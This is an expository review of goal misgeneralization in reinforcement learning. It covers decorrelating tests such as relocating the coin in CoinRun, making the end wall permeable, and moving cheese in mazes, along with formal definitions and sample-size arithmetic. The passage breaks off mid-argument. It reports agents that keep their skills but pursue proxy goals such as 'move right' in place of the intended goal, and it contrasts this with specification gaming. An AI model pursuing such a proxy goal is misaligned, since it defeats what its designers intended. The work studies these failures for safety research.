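# Decorrelating test environments and how many proxy goals one broken correlation rules out

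## Proxy goals and tests that separate them from the intended goal

A decorrelating test helps researchers work out which goal a trained artificial agent follows. The goal its designers have in mind, the intended goal, usually coincides with other features of the training environment. For example, the object to collect may always lie in the same corner or always have the same colour. An agent that does well in training may have learned to follow any of these features, or cues. In the test, the experimenter separates cues that went together in training, for instance by moving the object out of its corner, and watches where the agent goes.

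Most of these experiments train agents by reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes its environment (the picture on a game screen, for example) and chooses an action. Some actions earn a reward, a number the designer programmed into the game. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy over millions of steps so that it collects more reward. A level is one layout of the game. A program generates thousands of levels, and its settings determine their distribution, meaning which layouts occur and how often. The agent learns on levels from the training distribution, and the experimenter later tests it on levels from a test distribution, which may be the same or different. The random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of the training run, such as the network's starting weights, so two runs that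 differ only in their seed can produce different policies.

### Why a perfect training score leaves the goal open

A game called CoinRun illustrates the difficulty, although Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built it to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level, with a single coin at the far right and obstacles in between that kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns a reward. Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, then tested all nine on new levels. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels. The ninth agent, which trained on about two million different levels, did best.

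But the new levels came from the same generator, and the coin was again at the far right in every one. A policy that heads for the coin wherever it is and a policy that runs right and ignores the coin would jump the same obstacles, reach the coin, and earn the same reward on every level, old or new. "Go right" is here a proxy goal, a goal other than the intended one that produces the same or nearly the same behaviour in training. The two goals are perfectly correlated in training, and no number of levels can separate them as long as the generator keeps putting the coin in the same place.

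In CoinRun, the designer wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. This feedback is correct on every level, but it is compatible with more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with specification gaming, where the designer's reward is itself flawed and the agent exploits the flaw.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call the situation goal-environment ambiguity. Write $U$ for the training objective, $\tilde U$ for some other goal, $\pi$ for a policy and $\mathcal S$ for the set of training distributions. Training is ambiguous between the two goals if, for every distribution $\sigma$ in $\mathcal S$,

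$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E^{\pi}_{\sigma}[U] \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E^{\pi}_{\sigma}[\tilde U],$$

which means that exactly the same policies are best for both. They then prove a short impossibility result. Suppose that a training procedure could return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions, and that pursuing $\tilde U$ goes badly wrong by the standard of $U$ somewhere outside them. Then the procedure may return an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ out there.

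The proof shows that an agent may learn a proxy goal, but not how likely this is. According to Shah and colleagues, the outcome depends on the inductive bias of the network and the training algorithm (their built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and on chance effects such as the starting weights. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to pick up proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they rest on simpler features or because they bring reward more often along the way. That is a reasonable guess about which proxies to suspect. Finding out which one a particular agent has learned requires testing it in a changed environment, because the training score can't distinguish between them.

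### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

An agent can do badly in a changed environment for two different reasons. Shah and colleagues show both with a single agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. During training, an expert bot visits the spheres correctly, so the agent can learn the order by watching. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. When they leave the view alone but replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoids obstacles as skilfully as before, but it follows the anti-expert, incurring repeated penalties that it can observe.

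The upside-down case is a capability failure because the agent has lost the skill. The anti-expert case is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues count a run as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it misses the coin and reaches the end of the level.

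They also define goal misgeneralization formally, by comparing two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes through a test level. The first is that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$ from a large family of goals; averaging over the family gives the path a probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The second is that the agent is a "device", an arbitrary rule with no goal behind it, which gives the path a probability $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They count it as goal misgeneralization when the agent gets low reward on the test levels and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. When they tried this in a small gridworld, a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck once its starting square had changed.

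The same formalism explains why only a competent failure is informative about goals. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two candidates (hypotheses about which goal or cue drives the behaviour) change as follows once the experimenter has seen the path:

$$\frac{P(R_1\mid\tau)}{P(R_2\mid\tau)} \;=\; \frac{p(\tau\mid R_1)}{p(\tau\mid R_2)}\cdot\frac{P(R_1)}{P(R_2)}.$$

Let $R_1$ be "go right" and $R_2$ be "get the coin". If an agent runs past a coin in the middle of the level and continues to the end, its behavior is likely under $R_1$ and very unlikely under $R_2$, so the odds shift heavily towards "go right". If the agent falls into a pit before it gets near the coin, its behavior is about equally unlikely under both, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the odds barely change.

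Nobody computes these quantities outside toy worlds. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable and that a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also criticizes a semi-formal definition along these lines for not formally defining "low reward".

Shah and colleagues add that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test situation. They provisionally define "capable" as needing only a little further tuning to achieve it. If an experimenter moved the coin onto a ledge that the agent had never learned to climb, running past it would be poor evidence of indifference to coins. Langosco and colleagues accordingly place their relocated coins only where the agent can reach them.

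A decorrelating test therefore gives a result only if the agent is still competent in the changed environment. The agent passes if it behaves as the intended goal predicts, and it fails if it competently does something else.

### Distinguishing levels

Only some changes to a level separate a proxy from the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) specifies exactly which levels do. Let $\theta$ be a level, $R$ the intended goal and $\tilde R$ a proxy goal, both written as reward functions. The expected return $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected total discounted reward under $R$ when policy $\pi$ acts on level $\theta$, where a reward that comes $t$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^{t}$ for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

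A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\ \subseteq\ \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Now fix a constant $C\ge 0$. A level is possibly $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best achievable return under the intended goal by more than $C$. In symbols, there is a $\pi$ in $\arg\max_{\pi'} V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)$ with

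$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\ <\ \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C.$$

With $C=0$, every level belongs to one of the two classes. With a larger $C$, levels where pursuing the proxy does only slightly worse on the intended goal belong to neither.

In their simplest environment, a mouse moves through a maze on a 13 by 13 grid and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. Under the proxy goal, it would instead receive 1 for its first visit to the top-left corner. A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in that corner, because a shortest path to the cheese is then also a shortest path to the corner. Levels with the cheese elsewhere are usually distinguishing.

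The word "possibly" is there because a proxy goal rarely determines everything an agent does. Suppose the mouse starts ten steps from the cheese and ten steps from the corner, and the corner is twenty steps from the cheese. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use, going straight to the cheese returns $0.999^{9}\approx 0.991$. Two other policies are optimal for the proxy. One walks to the corner and stays there, for a return of 0. The other walks to the corner and then, with nothing left to gain from the proxy, goes on to the cheese, for a return of $0.999^{29}\approx 0.971$. That is only about 0.02 less than the direct route, so an experimenter who looked only at the score could easily take the second agent for a cheese-seeker, although its detour to the corner shows otherwise.

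In the extreme case, walls seal off the corner. No policy can then earn any reward from the proxy, so all policies are equally good for the proxy, including one that avoids the cheese. The level formally counts as distinguishing, but it is of very little use as a test because a corner-seeking agent might do anything. Friedl and colleagues use a stricter notion in their impossibility result. One goal substantially diverges from another if, under some distribution, all of the policies that are best for the first do very badly on the second. Tests meant to infer a goal from behaviour should aim for this condition. The looser condition, which requires only some of the best policies for the proxy to do badly on the intended goal, suits Abdel Sadek and colleagues' question of whether training on a level could ever discourage pursuit of the proxy.

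That purpose also explains why the definition covers policies that serve the proxy at the expense of the intended goal, but not the reverse. The definition always refers to one named proxy, so a level can be distinguishing for one proxy and non-distinguishing for another. The paper's second environment, for example, adds a dish to the maze. If the cheese sits on the dish somewhere in the middle of the maze, the level is non-distinguishing for the proxy "go to the dish", because the mouse reaches the cheese and the dish on the same square, but it is distinguishing for "go to the corner". An experimenter who says that a test separates the intended goal from "the proxy" has therefore already chosen which proxy to worry about.

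Randomly generated test levels do not always separate the proxy goal from the intended one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues place walls and cheese at random, the cheese sometimes still lands in the corner, and sometimes walls cut it off from the mouse, so every policy scores zero. The second case is why they say only that "most" levels with the cheese away from the corner distinguish the two goals. These flawed levels are a small share of the batch, but those with unreachable cheese limit the score that even a perfect cheese-seeker can achieve.

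A proxy goal can survive training that includes some distinguishing levels. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and scale the rewards so that every return lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible on the non-distinguishing levels and loses at most 1 on each of the others, so its average return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible. Real training never quite reaches the best possible return, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training could end on the proxy policy. An agent that comes within one per cent of the top score could therefore be pursuing a goal that fails on one level in a hundred. For this reason, some training methods search for distinguishing levels and replay them more often. A decorrelating test uses a batch made up almost entirely of distinguishing levels.

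### How experimenters break a correlation

Five operations recur in the literature.

- Relocate a cue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions, one per level.
- Randomize a cue's position. Langosco and colleagues put the CoinRun coin at a random accessible spot in each test level.
- Set two cues against each other. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, so that it had to choose between the colour and the shape.
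- Remove or hide a cue. In the table-tennis game Pong, researchers made the opponent invisible.
- Reverse the relative numbers of two objects. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it with twice as many keys as chests.

When a test moves only one cue, the goal stays well defined, and the agent should still go to the cheese. The right behaviour is less clear when a test puts two cues in conflict. An agent that has only ever seen yellow lines has not been trained to prefer red lines to yellow gems or the reverse, so whether chasing the gem counts as a failure depends on what the designer meant.

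In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) train maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offer them pairs of objects. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and $\binom{24}{2}=276$ pairs. For each pair, the researchers run 100 episodes and record which object the agent reaches first, or whether it reaches neither. Brown and Young fit a single score for each object on three quarters of the data, and the scores correctly predict which object an agent picks more often for about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. So the agents have something like consistent preferences, even though the training objective does not constrain these choices. Tests that make the agents choose between cues can measure those preferences. Their shape preferences tended to be stronger than their colour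 preferences.

Hiding a cue is the bluntest of the five, and its results are the hardest to interpret. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives an example from Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions, sampled over 100,000 frames of random play, correlate at 99.6 per cent. Agents that thoroughly beat this opponent in the ordinary game cannot return the ball once the opponent is invisible. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduces 50 such variations on 16 Atari games, describes Pong agents as following the enemy's paddle instead of the ball. That is plausible, but an agent that cannot return the ball shows no visible competence, and it may fail partly because a screen with a missing paddle is unfamiliar. The result is good evidence that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle for information. It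 is weaker evidence about goals, since an agent whose only goal was to win the point, but which had learned to locate the ball from the paddle, would fail in the same way.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) partly answers this objection by choosing changes that should be harmless. Its variations either make an Atari game simpler or alter something that should not matter for play, such as a colour. An agent that had learned the task should do at least as well as before, so a drop in its score suggests that it relied on a superficial cue. The drop alone does not show what the agent is now trying to do, if anything, so the experimenter has to watch it play.

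Whichever operation an experimenter picks, it decorrelates some cues and leaves others correlated. Moving the coin away from the end of a CoinRun level separates "get the coin" from both "go right" and "go to the end wall", but it doesn't separate those two proxies from each other. Langosco and colleagues needed a further test for that, with an end wall that the agent could walk through. How many candidate goals does one such test rule out, and when an agent passes, which candidates still fit everything it has done in training and in the test?

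## The relocated coin in CoinRun

Researchers put the same kind of CoinRun agent through two decorrelating tests in a row. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. In these levels, the coin always lay against the wall at the far right, and touching it earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The policy was a neural network without memory, so it chose each action from the current picture alone. After training, the researchers moved the coin to a random spot within the agent's reach and let the agent play without further learning.

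The agents generally ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level. They still got over the obstacles on the way, and agents from ten random seeds behaved alike. Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post about an early version of the work, suggests that training produces an agent like this because "move as far right as possible" is very simple in terms of the agent's actions. A policy that goes for the coin first has to find it in the image, which brings no extra reward as long as the coin is always at the end.

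The result also held when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, again using ten seeds. Their agents went to the end of the level and typically left the coin behind. In Shah and colleagues' videos, the agent dodges monsters, misses the coin, reaches the end and stays there until time runs out, for a reward of zero. They label these videos as cherry-picked and link to randomly selected ones beside them.

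jbkjr and Langosco also moved the coin for an agent that somebody else had trained, the one that Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had dissected in *Understanding RL Vision*. It too ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it. Hilton pointed out in a comment on the post that his agent had learned on the original CoinRun, whereas the test used a later version that looks slightly different. For that agent two things changed at once, so its behaviour is weaker evidence than the rest.

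### Accidental contact and the invisible coin

An agent that runs through a level often touches the coin without aiming for it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) wrote a simple policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. On levels with randomly placed coins, it got the coin 55.50 per cent of the time. The policy uses no information from the screen, but an experimenter who saw only its score might conclude that it was partly aiming for the coin.

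A coin count therefore needs a baseline. Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to work out how often a policy that could not see the coin would hit it anyway. If an agent collects visible coins more often than invisible ones, then seeing the coin changes what the agent does.

The comparison came out less clean than the paper's own description of an agent that "generally ignores the coin completely". Even agents that had only ever trained with the coin at the end of the level misgeneralized less often than the invisible-coin baseline. To see what could lie behind this, let $c$ be the share of test runs in which the agent gets the coin, $d$ the share that are capability failures and $g$ the share that are goal misgeneralization. Every run is one of the three, so

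$$g = 1 - c - d.$$

If $g$ is lower with a visible coin than with an invisible one, then $c+d$ must be higher. $c$ may be higher because the agent is slightly drawn to coins, which would be unsurprising, since a coin was the last thing it saw before every reward in training. Or $d$ may be higher because an unfamiliar coin in the middle of a level confuses the agent, so it dies or gets stuck more often. Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, so we can't tell from their plot which explanation is right.

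Shah and colleagues ran the same comparison in their replication and got a different result. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. They conclude that the agents pick up coins by running into them on the way to the end, rather than by steering towards them.

"Ignores the coin" is thus a fair description of Shah and colleagues' agents, but probably a little too strong for Langosco and colleagues' agents. It is safer to say that neither set of agents goes out of its way for a coin. This shows that their behaviour is not organized around getting the coin, though the coin may still slightly influence the path they take.

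### How many levels it takes to tell two rates apart

Armstrong and colleagues also trained a standard agent as Langosco and colleagues did, on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, 3.63 percentage points more than their simple policy.

Is that difference more than chance? Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two true rates, and let $n$ be the number of levels on which each policy plays. Suppose an experimenter uses the usual 5 per cent significance level and wants to detect a real difference four times out of five. The standard formula gives

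$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 7.84\times\frac{0.489}{0.00132}\approx 2{,}900.$$

So each policy needs about 2,900 levels. With a hundred levels each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 points either way, and the two policies would usually be hard to tell apart. With 50,000 levels each, the margin shrinks to about 0.6 points, so a difference of 3.63 points is far outside it. Letting both policies play the same levels would reduce the number needed, because many levels turn out the same way for both. Since $n$ grows with the inverse square of the difference, detecting a gap of one point at these rates takes about 39,000 levels each.

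The same arithmetic applies to Shah and colleagues' null result. They evaluated each of ten agents on 1,000 episodes with a visible coin and 1,000 without. If the episodes are independent, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a pull toward the coin of three or four points but not one of half a point.

Armstrong and colleagues' 3.63-point advantage for the trained agent is not due to chance, but it need not mean that the agent seeks coins. Their simple policy cannot see the coin, but it also lacks skill. It runs into monsters and lava, and a policy that dies early meets fewer coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent's whole advantage comes from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The comparison could also hide a real tendency to seek coins, because a policy that jumps at random may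 touch coins that a practised runner passes underneath. Making the coin invisible avoids this problem because the agent keeps its skills and only loses sight of the coin. The two baselines are not interchangeable. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the earlier paper's, and that one of its authors confirmed to them that the baselines differ.

Testing on more levels also cannot show how much the rate would vary between agents trained from different seeds. Armstrong and colleagues describe training one standard agent, and testing it on fifty thousand levels determines only that agent's rate, though very precisely.

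Single runs are more informative here than averages. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the standard agent has reached the right-hand wall and keeps jumping against it, while the coin lies in plain view on the ground behind the agent. The agent can't get any further right, so it would lose nothing under the proxy goal by fetching the coin. An agent with the goal of reaching the end and a weaker goal of collecting coins should therefore turn round. This one doesn't, though that may be because it was trained to run right and has had little practice at going left.

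### "Move right" or "reach the wall"

Relocating the coin does not show whether the agent is moving right for as long as it can or heading for the end wall. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the paper, described the learned proxy as reaching the far right end of the level. The 2022 version, which followed another test, describes it as moving right.

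This test relies on the agent's network having two outputs, which share the layers that process the picture. The actor, which is the policy, chooses the next action, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. During training, the algorithm strengthens actions that turn out better than the critic estimated and weakens those that turn out worse. When the agent plays, only the actor chooses actions, so its choices can disagree with the critic's estimates in situations that never came up in training.

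Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, averaging its estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. Whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage. This makes sense because reward always came at the end wall during training, so a network that detects the wall can predict the reward without detecting the coin.

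They then replaced the end wall with one that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it kept moving right and went through. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaks when the agent is just to the left of the wall and then falls, so an actor that followed the estimates should stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through. If the runs are independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the agent would stop at such a wall less than 3 per cent of the time.

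So the actor behaves as though its goal were to move right, while the critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They conclude that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned to assign high value to the right things, since the actor need not follow the critic outside the training levels. The same gap can make value estimates a misleading guide to an agent's goal. Here they would have given the wrong answer, because they point to the wall and the agent walks through it.

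The evidence on whether the coin affects the critic's estimate is a little more mixed than the 950 images suggest. Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which mark the pixels that most affect that estimate. The end wall stands out in these maps, but the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws occasionally do too. Langosco and colleagues say the maps alone show only that the wall matters more than the coin, which might still matter somewhat.

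Hilton and colleagues' earlier analysis had seemed to show that their agent's critic assigned positive value to the coin. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with a relocated coin, the critic generally no longer did so. On ordinary levels, one internal feature of the network had seemed to detect coins. On the changed levels, coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive. Hilton objected that they had used the changed levels to select which features to examine, so a coin feature with a small effect on value might not have been selected. Even so, the episode shows that looking inside a network does not avoid the original problem, because if the coin and the wall always appear together in the images a researcher analyses, it is hard to tell which of them the network is responding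 to.

### What the two tests leave standing

The table lists six candidates for the actor's goal. All of them fit everything the agent did on the training levels.

| Candidate | Relocated coin | Wall the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin, wherever it is | Does not fit | (already out) |
| Be at the end wall | Fits | Does not fit |
| Touch the end wall once, then keep running | Fits | Fits |
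| Move right | Fits | Fits |
| Move right, with a slight pull towards visible coins | Fits | Fits |
| Get a coin, but only recognize it next to the end wall | Fits | Unclear |

Relocating the coin ruled out one candidate on this list, and making the wall permeable ruled out another. Langosco and colleagues favour "move right", the simplest of the four that remain. The others are less natural, but the tests do not rule them out.

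One candidate goal is "touch the end wall once". Training episodes ended as soon as the agent reached the coin at the wall, so the agent never learned what to do afterwards. An agent with this goal would have no reason to stop after touching the wall, and might well keep running. Only an agent with the goal of being at the wall would be expected to stay there. A level with the wall on the left and open ground on the right would more clearly separate "touch the wall" from "move right".

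The last row is about perception. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained on a fixed coin might not recognize the coin when it lies elsewhere. Such an agent would run past a relocated coin even if its goal were to reach the coin. The inconclusive results about coin features suggest that the way Hilton and colleagues' network detects coins depends on the surroundings. If so, indifference to coins and failure to recognize this one would produce the same run. The difference doesn't matter for predicting whether the agent will fetch the coin, but it would matter for the remedy, since a failure of recognition might need only better training of the network's vision.

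The table also leaves out candidates that nobody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues suggest one candidate themselves, "navigate towards a tall, left-facing wall", and say that for their purposes it is enough to show that a plausible proxy exists. That standard is reasonable for demonstrating goal misgeneralization, but meeting it does not identify the goal.

### Training on levels with moved coins

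One remedy for a coin that never moves in training is to move it sometimes. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly on 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 per cent of levels, and tested each agent on levels where the coin was always placed randomly. Two per cent was enough for a large improvement, and higher percentages did better still. adamShimi, a reader of jbkjr and Langosco's post, read off the plot that 2 per cent cuts the frequency of goal misgeneralization to about a third.

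This is a surprisingly strong effect for such a small change. An agent that always runs right loses reward only on the levels with a moved coin, and only on those where it misses the coin. If it hits moved coins by accident about 59 per cent of the time, like Armstrong and colleagues' standard agent, then with 2 per cent of such levels it loses

$$0.02\times(1-0.59)\approx 0.008,$$

or less than one per cent of the coins it would otherwise get. The average score in training would hardly distinguish the two goals, yet the training algorithm still moved the agents a long way towards the intended one. One reason may be that the algorithm learns from single runs and not from the average. Each missed coin produces a run with no reward at all where the critic expected plenty. The share needed is different in other environments, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found when they varied it.

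The same reader also noticed that capability failures became more frequent in the 2021 plot as goal misgeneralization fell. He guessed that a few moved coins teach the agent that it must do something more complicated than run right, before it has become competent at doing it. Nobody seems to have tested this guess on CoinRun. An agent that dies on the way to the end can't count as misgeneralizing, so part of the fall in goal misgeneralization might come from agents failing earlier. This is unlikely to explain most of the fall, given what Shah and colleagues found with a different kind of change to the training levels.

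Shah and colleagues moved the coin a short way on many levels, rather than anywhere on a few. They chose its horizontal position at random from a range ending at the far right of the level, in steps of 10 per cent of the level's length, then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid. In one condition the range covered the last 20 per cent of the level. That gives three possible positions, so the coin lay short of the end on about two thirds of the training levels, though never far from it. The agents trained this way collected the coin wherever it was, including in parts of the level where they had never seen one, and still dodged monsters and obstacles. They earned more reward, which comes only from coins, so the improvement can't be an artefact of more deaths.

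An agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level could have learned "run right until near the end, then look for the coin" and scored just as well in training. The agents did not learn this, which suggests that once a purely directional policy stops working, the network easily learns to go for the coin, perhaps more easily than it learns a rule that depends on position. But this result is specific to coins in CoinRun, where the designer knew that the coin's position was the problem. Shah and colleagues warn that in general a designer has to anticipate all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment. The moved coins also kept the same colour and shape, so these agents may be following either.

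### Extrapolating the reward without new rewards

Armstrong and colleagues tried to get an agent to pursue the coin without rewarding it on any level with a moved coin. Their agent, ACE, is named after the proprietary Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. The algorithm compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two hypotheses about what the reward had been for, one corresponding to getting to the right and the other to getting the coin.

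A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two hypotheses and got the coin in 65.42 per cent of levels. For the full ACE agent, the algorithm presented a typical high-scoring picture for each hypothesis so that a person could choose between them. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. It got the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 test levels. In the level where the standard agent was stuck jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

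Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to goal misgeneralization in CoinRun. That is generous, given that the agent still fails to get the coin on more than a quarter of the levels and that others cannot inspect the algorithm. It is also unclear how well the method would work with more candidate goals, since it produced two hypotheses in a game where two were known to matter, and a person could tell them apart at a glance.

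Their numbers also show that coins accounting for at least 12.57 percentage points of the standard agent's misses were reachable. The further training was short, at a two-thousandth of the 200 million steps that the standard agent received. If ACE started from a comparable agent, the standard agent probably meets Shah and colleagues' tuning standard for being capable of the task. Its failure to turn round for the coin then seems to be due more to its goal than to an inability to walk left.

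### Recent work

Researchers still use CoinRun, though recent studies address other questions. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares five agents with different learning methods by mapping which parts of the picture influence them. Each agent plays ten generated levels. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on far more levels still did much worse on new ones, so if someone moved the coin for the five agents, a bad score might well reflect lost skill. Maps made with the coin in its usual place would have the same problem as the earlier analysis of Hilton and colleagues' agent.

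The 2 per cent result may depend on when in training the moved coins appear. Koch and colleagues set how often the coin moved, but did not study the effect of timing. In mazes, Brown and Young trained agents to reach one kind of object and then, in a second stage, another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If CoinRun agents behave the same way, an agent that trained for a long time with the coin at the end, and met moved coins only later, might need many more of them before it stopped running to the right.

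## Mazes with moved cheese and swapped colours

Langosco and colleagues also ran two decorrelating tests in mazes. In one, they moved the cheese away from the corner where it had always been during training. In the other, they made the agent choose between an object of the familiar colour and an object of the familiar shape. The agent seemed to head for the corner instead of the cheese and to prefer colour to shape, but both conclusions needed correcting after other researchers ran thousands of further tests on agents of the same kind. All the agents here are small networks that learned a single simple game.

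### Cheese in the corner

In Langosco and colleagues' task, the agent is a mouse that has to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The ordinary version of the game puts the cheese at a random spot, but they put it in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they then placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to that corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later used a similar task, with the top-left corner instead of the top-right.

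They then weakened the correlation by training a series of agents with the cheese at a random spot inside a square region in the top-right corner, varying the side of that region from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did in test mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising.

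This is surprising because, once the region is bigger than one square, a mouse that walked to the corner square and stopped there would miss much of the cheese even in training. A better candidate for the proxy is "go to the top-right region, then look for the cheese", which would do about as well in training as seeking the cheese from the start. Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents did not learn the corresponding rule when the coin's position varied over the last fifth of the level. So the amount of variety needed to break a location proxy differs from game to game.

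### Forced choices between cheese and corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these agents in detail, the one trained with a 5 by 5 region. Its network has 3.5 million adjustable weights.

The mazes have no loops, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The mouse starts at the bottom left. Its paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner usually start out the same and separate at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the agent's route can't be used to tell which of the two it is heading for. Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square or with the cheese inside the 5 by 5 region. That left 5,239 runs in which the agent had to choose between the path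 to the cheese and the path to the corner.

The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so "ignores the cheese" is a poor description of it, though it may still be right for the agent trained with the cheese in one fixed corner. Mini and colleagues report that the networks trained with regions of side 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

A slightly larger region may make such a difference because the mazes vary in size and the smallest are only 3 by 3. In those, a region of side 3 or more covers the whole maze, so the agent would have trained on at least some levels where the cheese could be anywhere. This is only a guess, but it fits the finding that only the networks trained with regions of side 1 and 2 did not go after distant cheese.

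Mini and colleagues next tried to predict, from the layout of each maze, whether the agent would reach the cheese. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. Of eleven features, they settled on three: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square ($d_1$), the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese ($d_2$), and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese ($d_3$). The fitted formula is

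$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=1.355-1.405\,d_1-0.577\,d_2-0.516\,d_3.$$

The size of the coefficients suggests that each distance is measured in standard deviations from its average. If so, the formula gives the agent a 79 per cent chance of reaching the cheese in an average maze. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner, with the other two distances unchanged, lowers the chance to 49 per cent. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the exact coefficients, because the distances are strongly correlated. They put more weight on the signs, which they report as stable across repeated fits.

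On mazes not used to fit it, the formula predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time, so using the three distances removes a little under two fifths of the errors. Most of the improvement comes from the distance between the cheese and the corner. Without it, accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent, whereas dropping either of the other two lowers it by less than a percentage point.

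### Several goals or one goal with two parts

Distances in the maze help to predict whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner, so its choice depends on the maze and is not simply random with fixed odds. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several context-dependent goals, heading for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

But a single, constant goal could also produce choices that depend on distance. Suppose the agent valued reaching the cheese at $v_1$ and reaching the corner at $v_2$, and discounted both by a factor $\gamma$ per step. At a decision square $n_1$ steps from the cheese and $n_2$ steps from the corner, it would go for the cheese whenever

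$$v_1\gamma^{\,n_1} > v_2\gamma^{\,n_2}.$$

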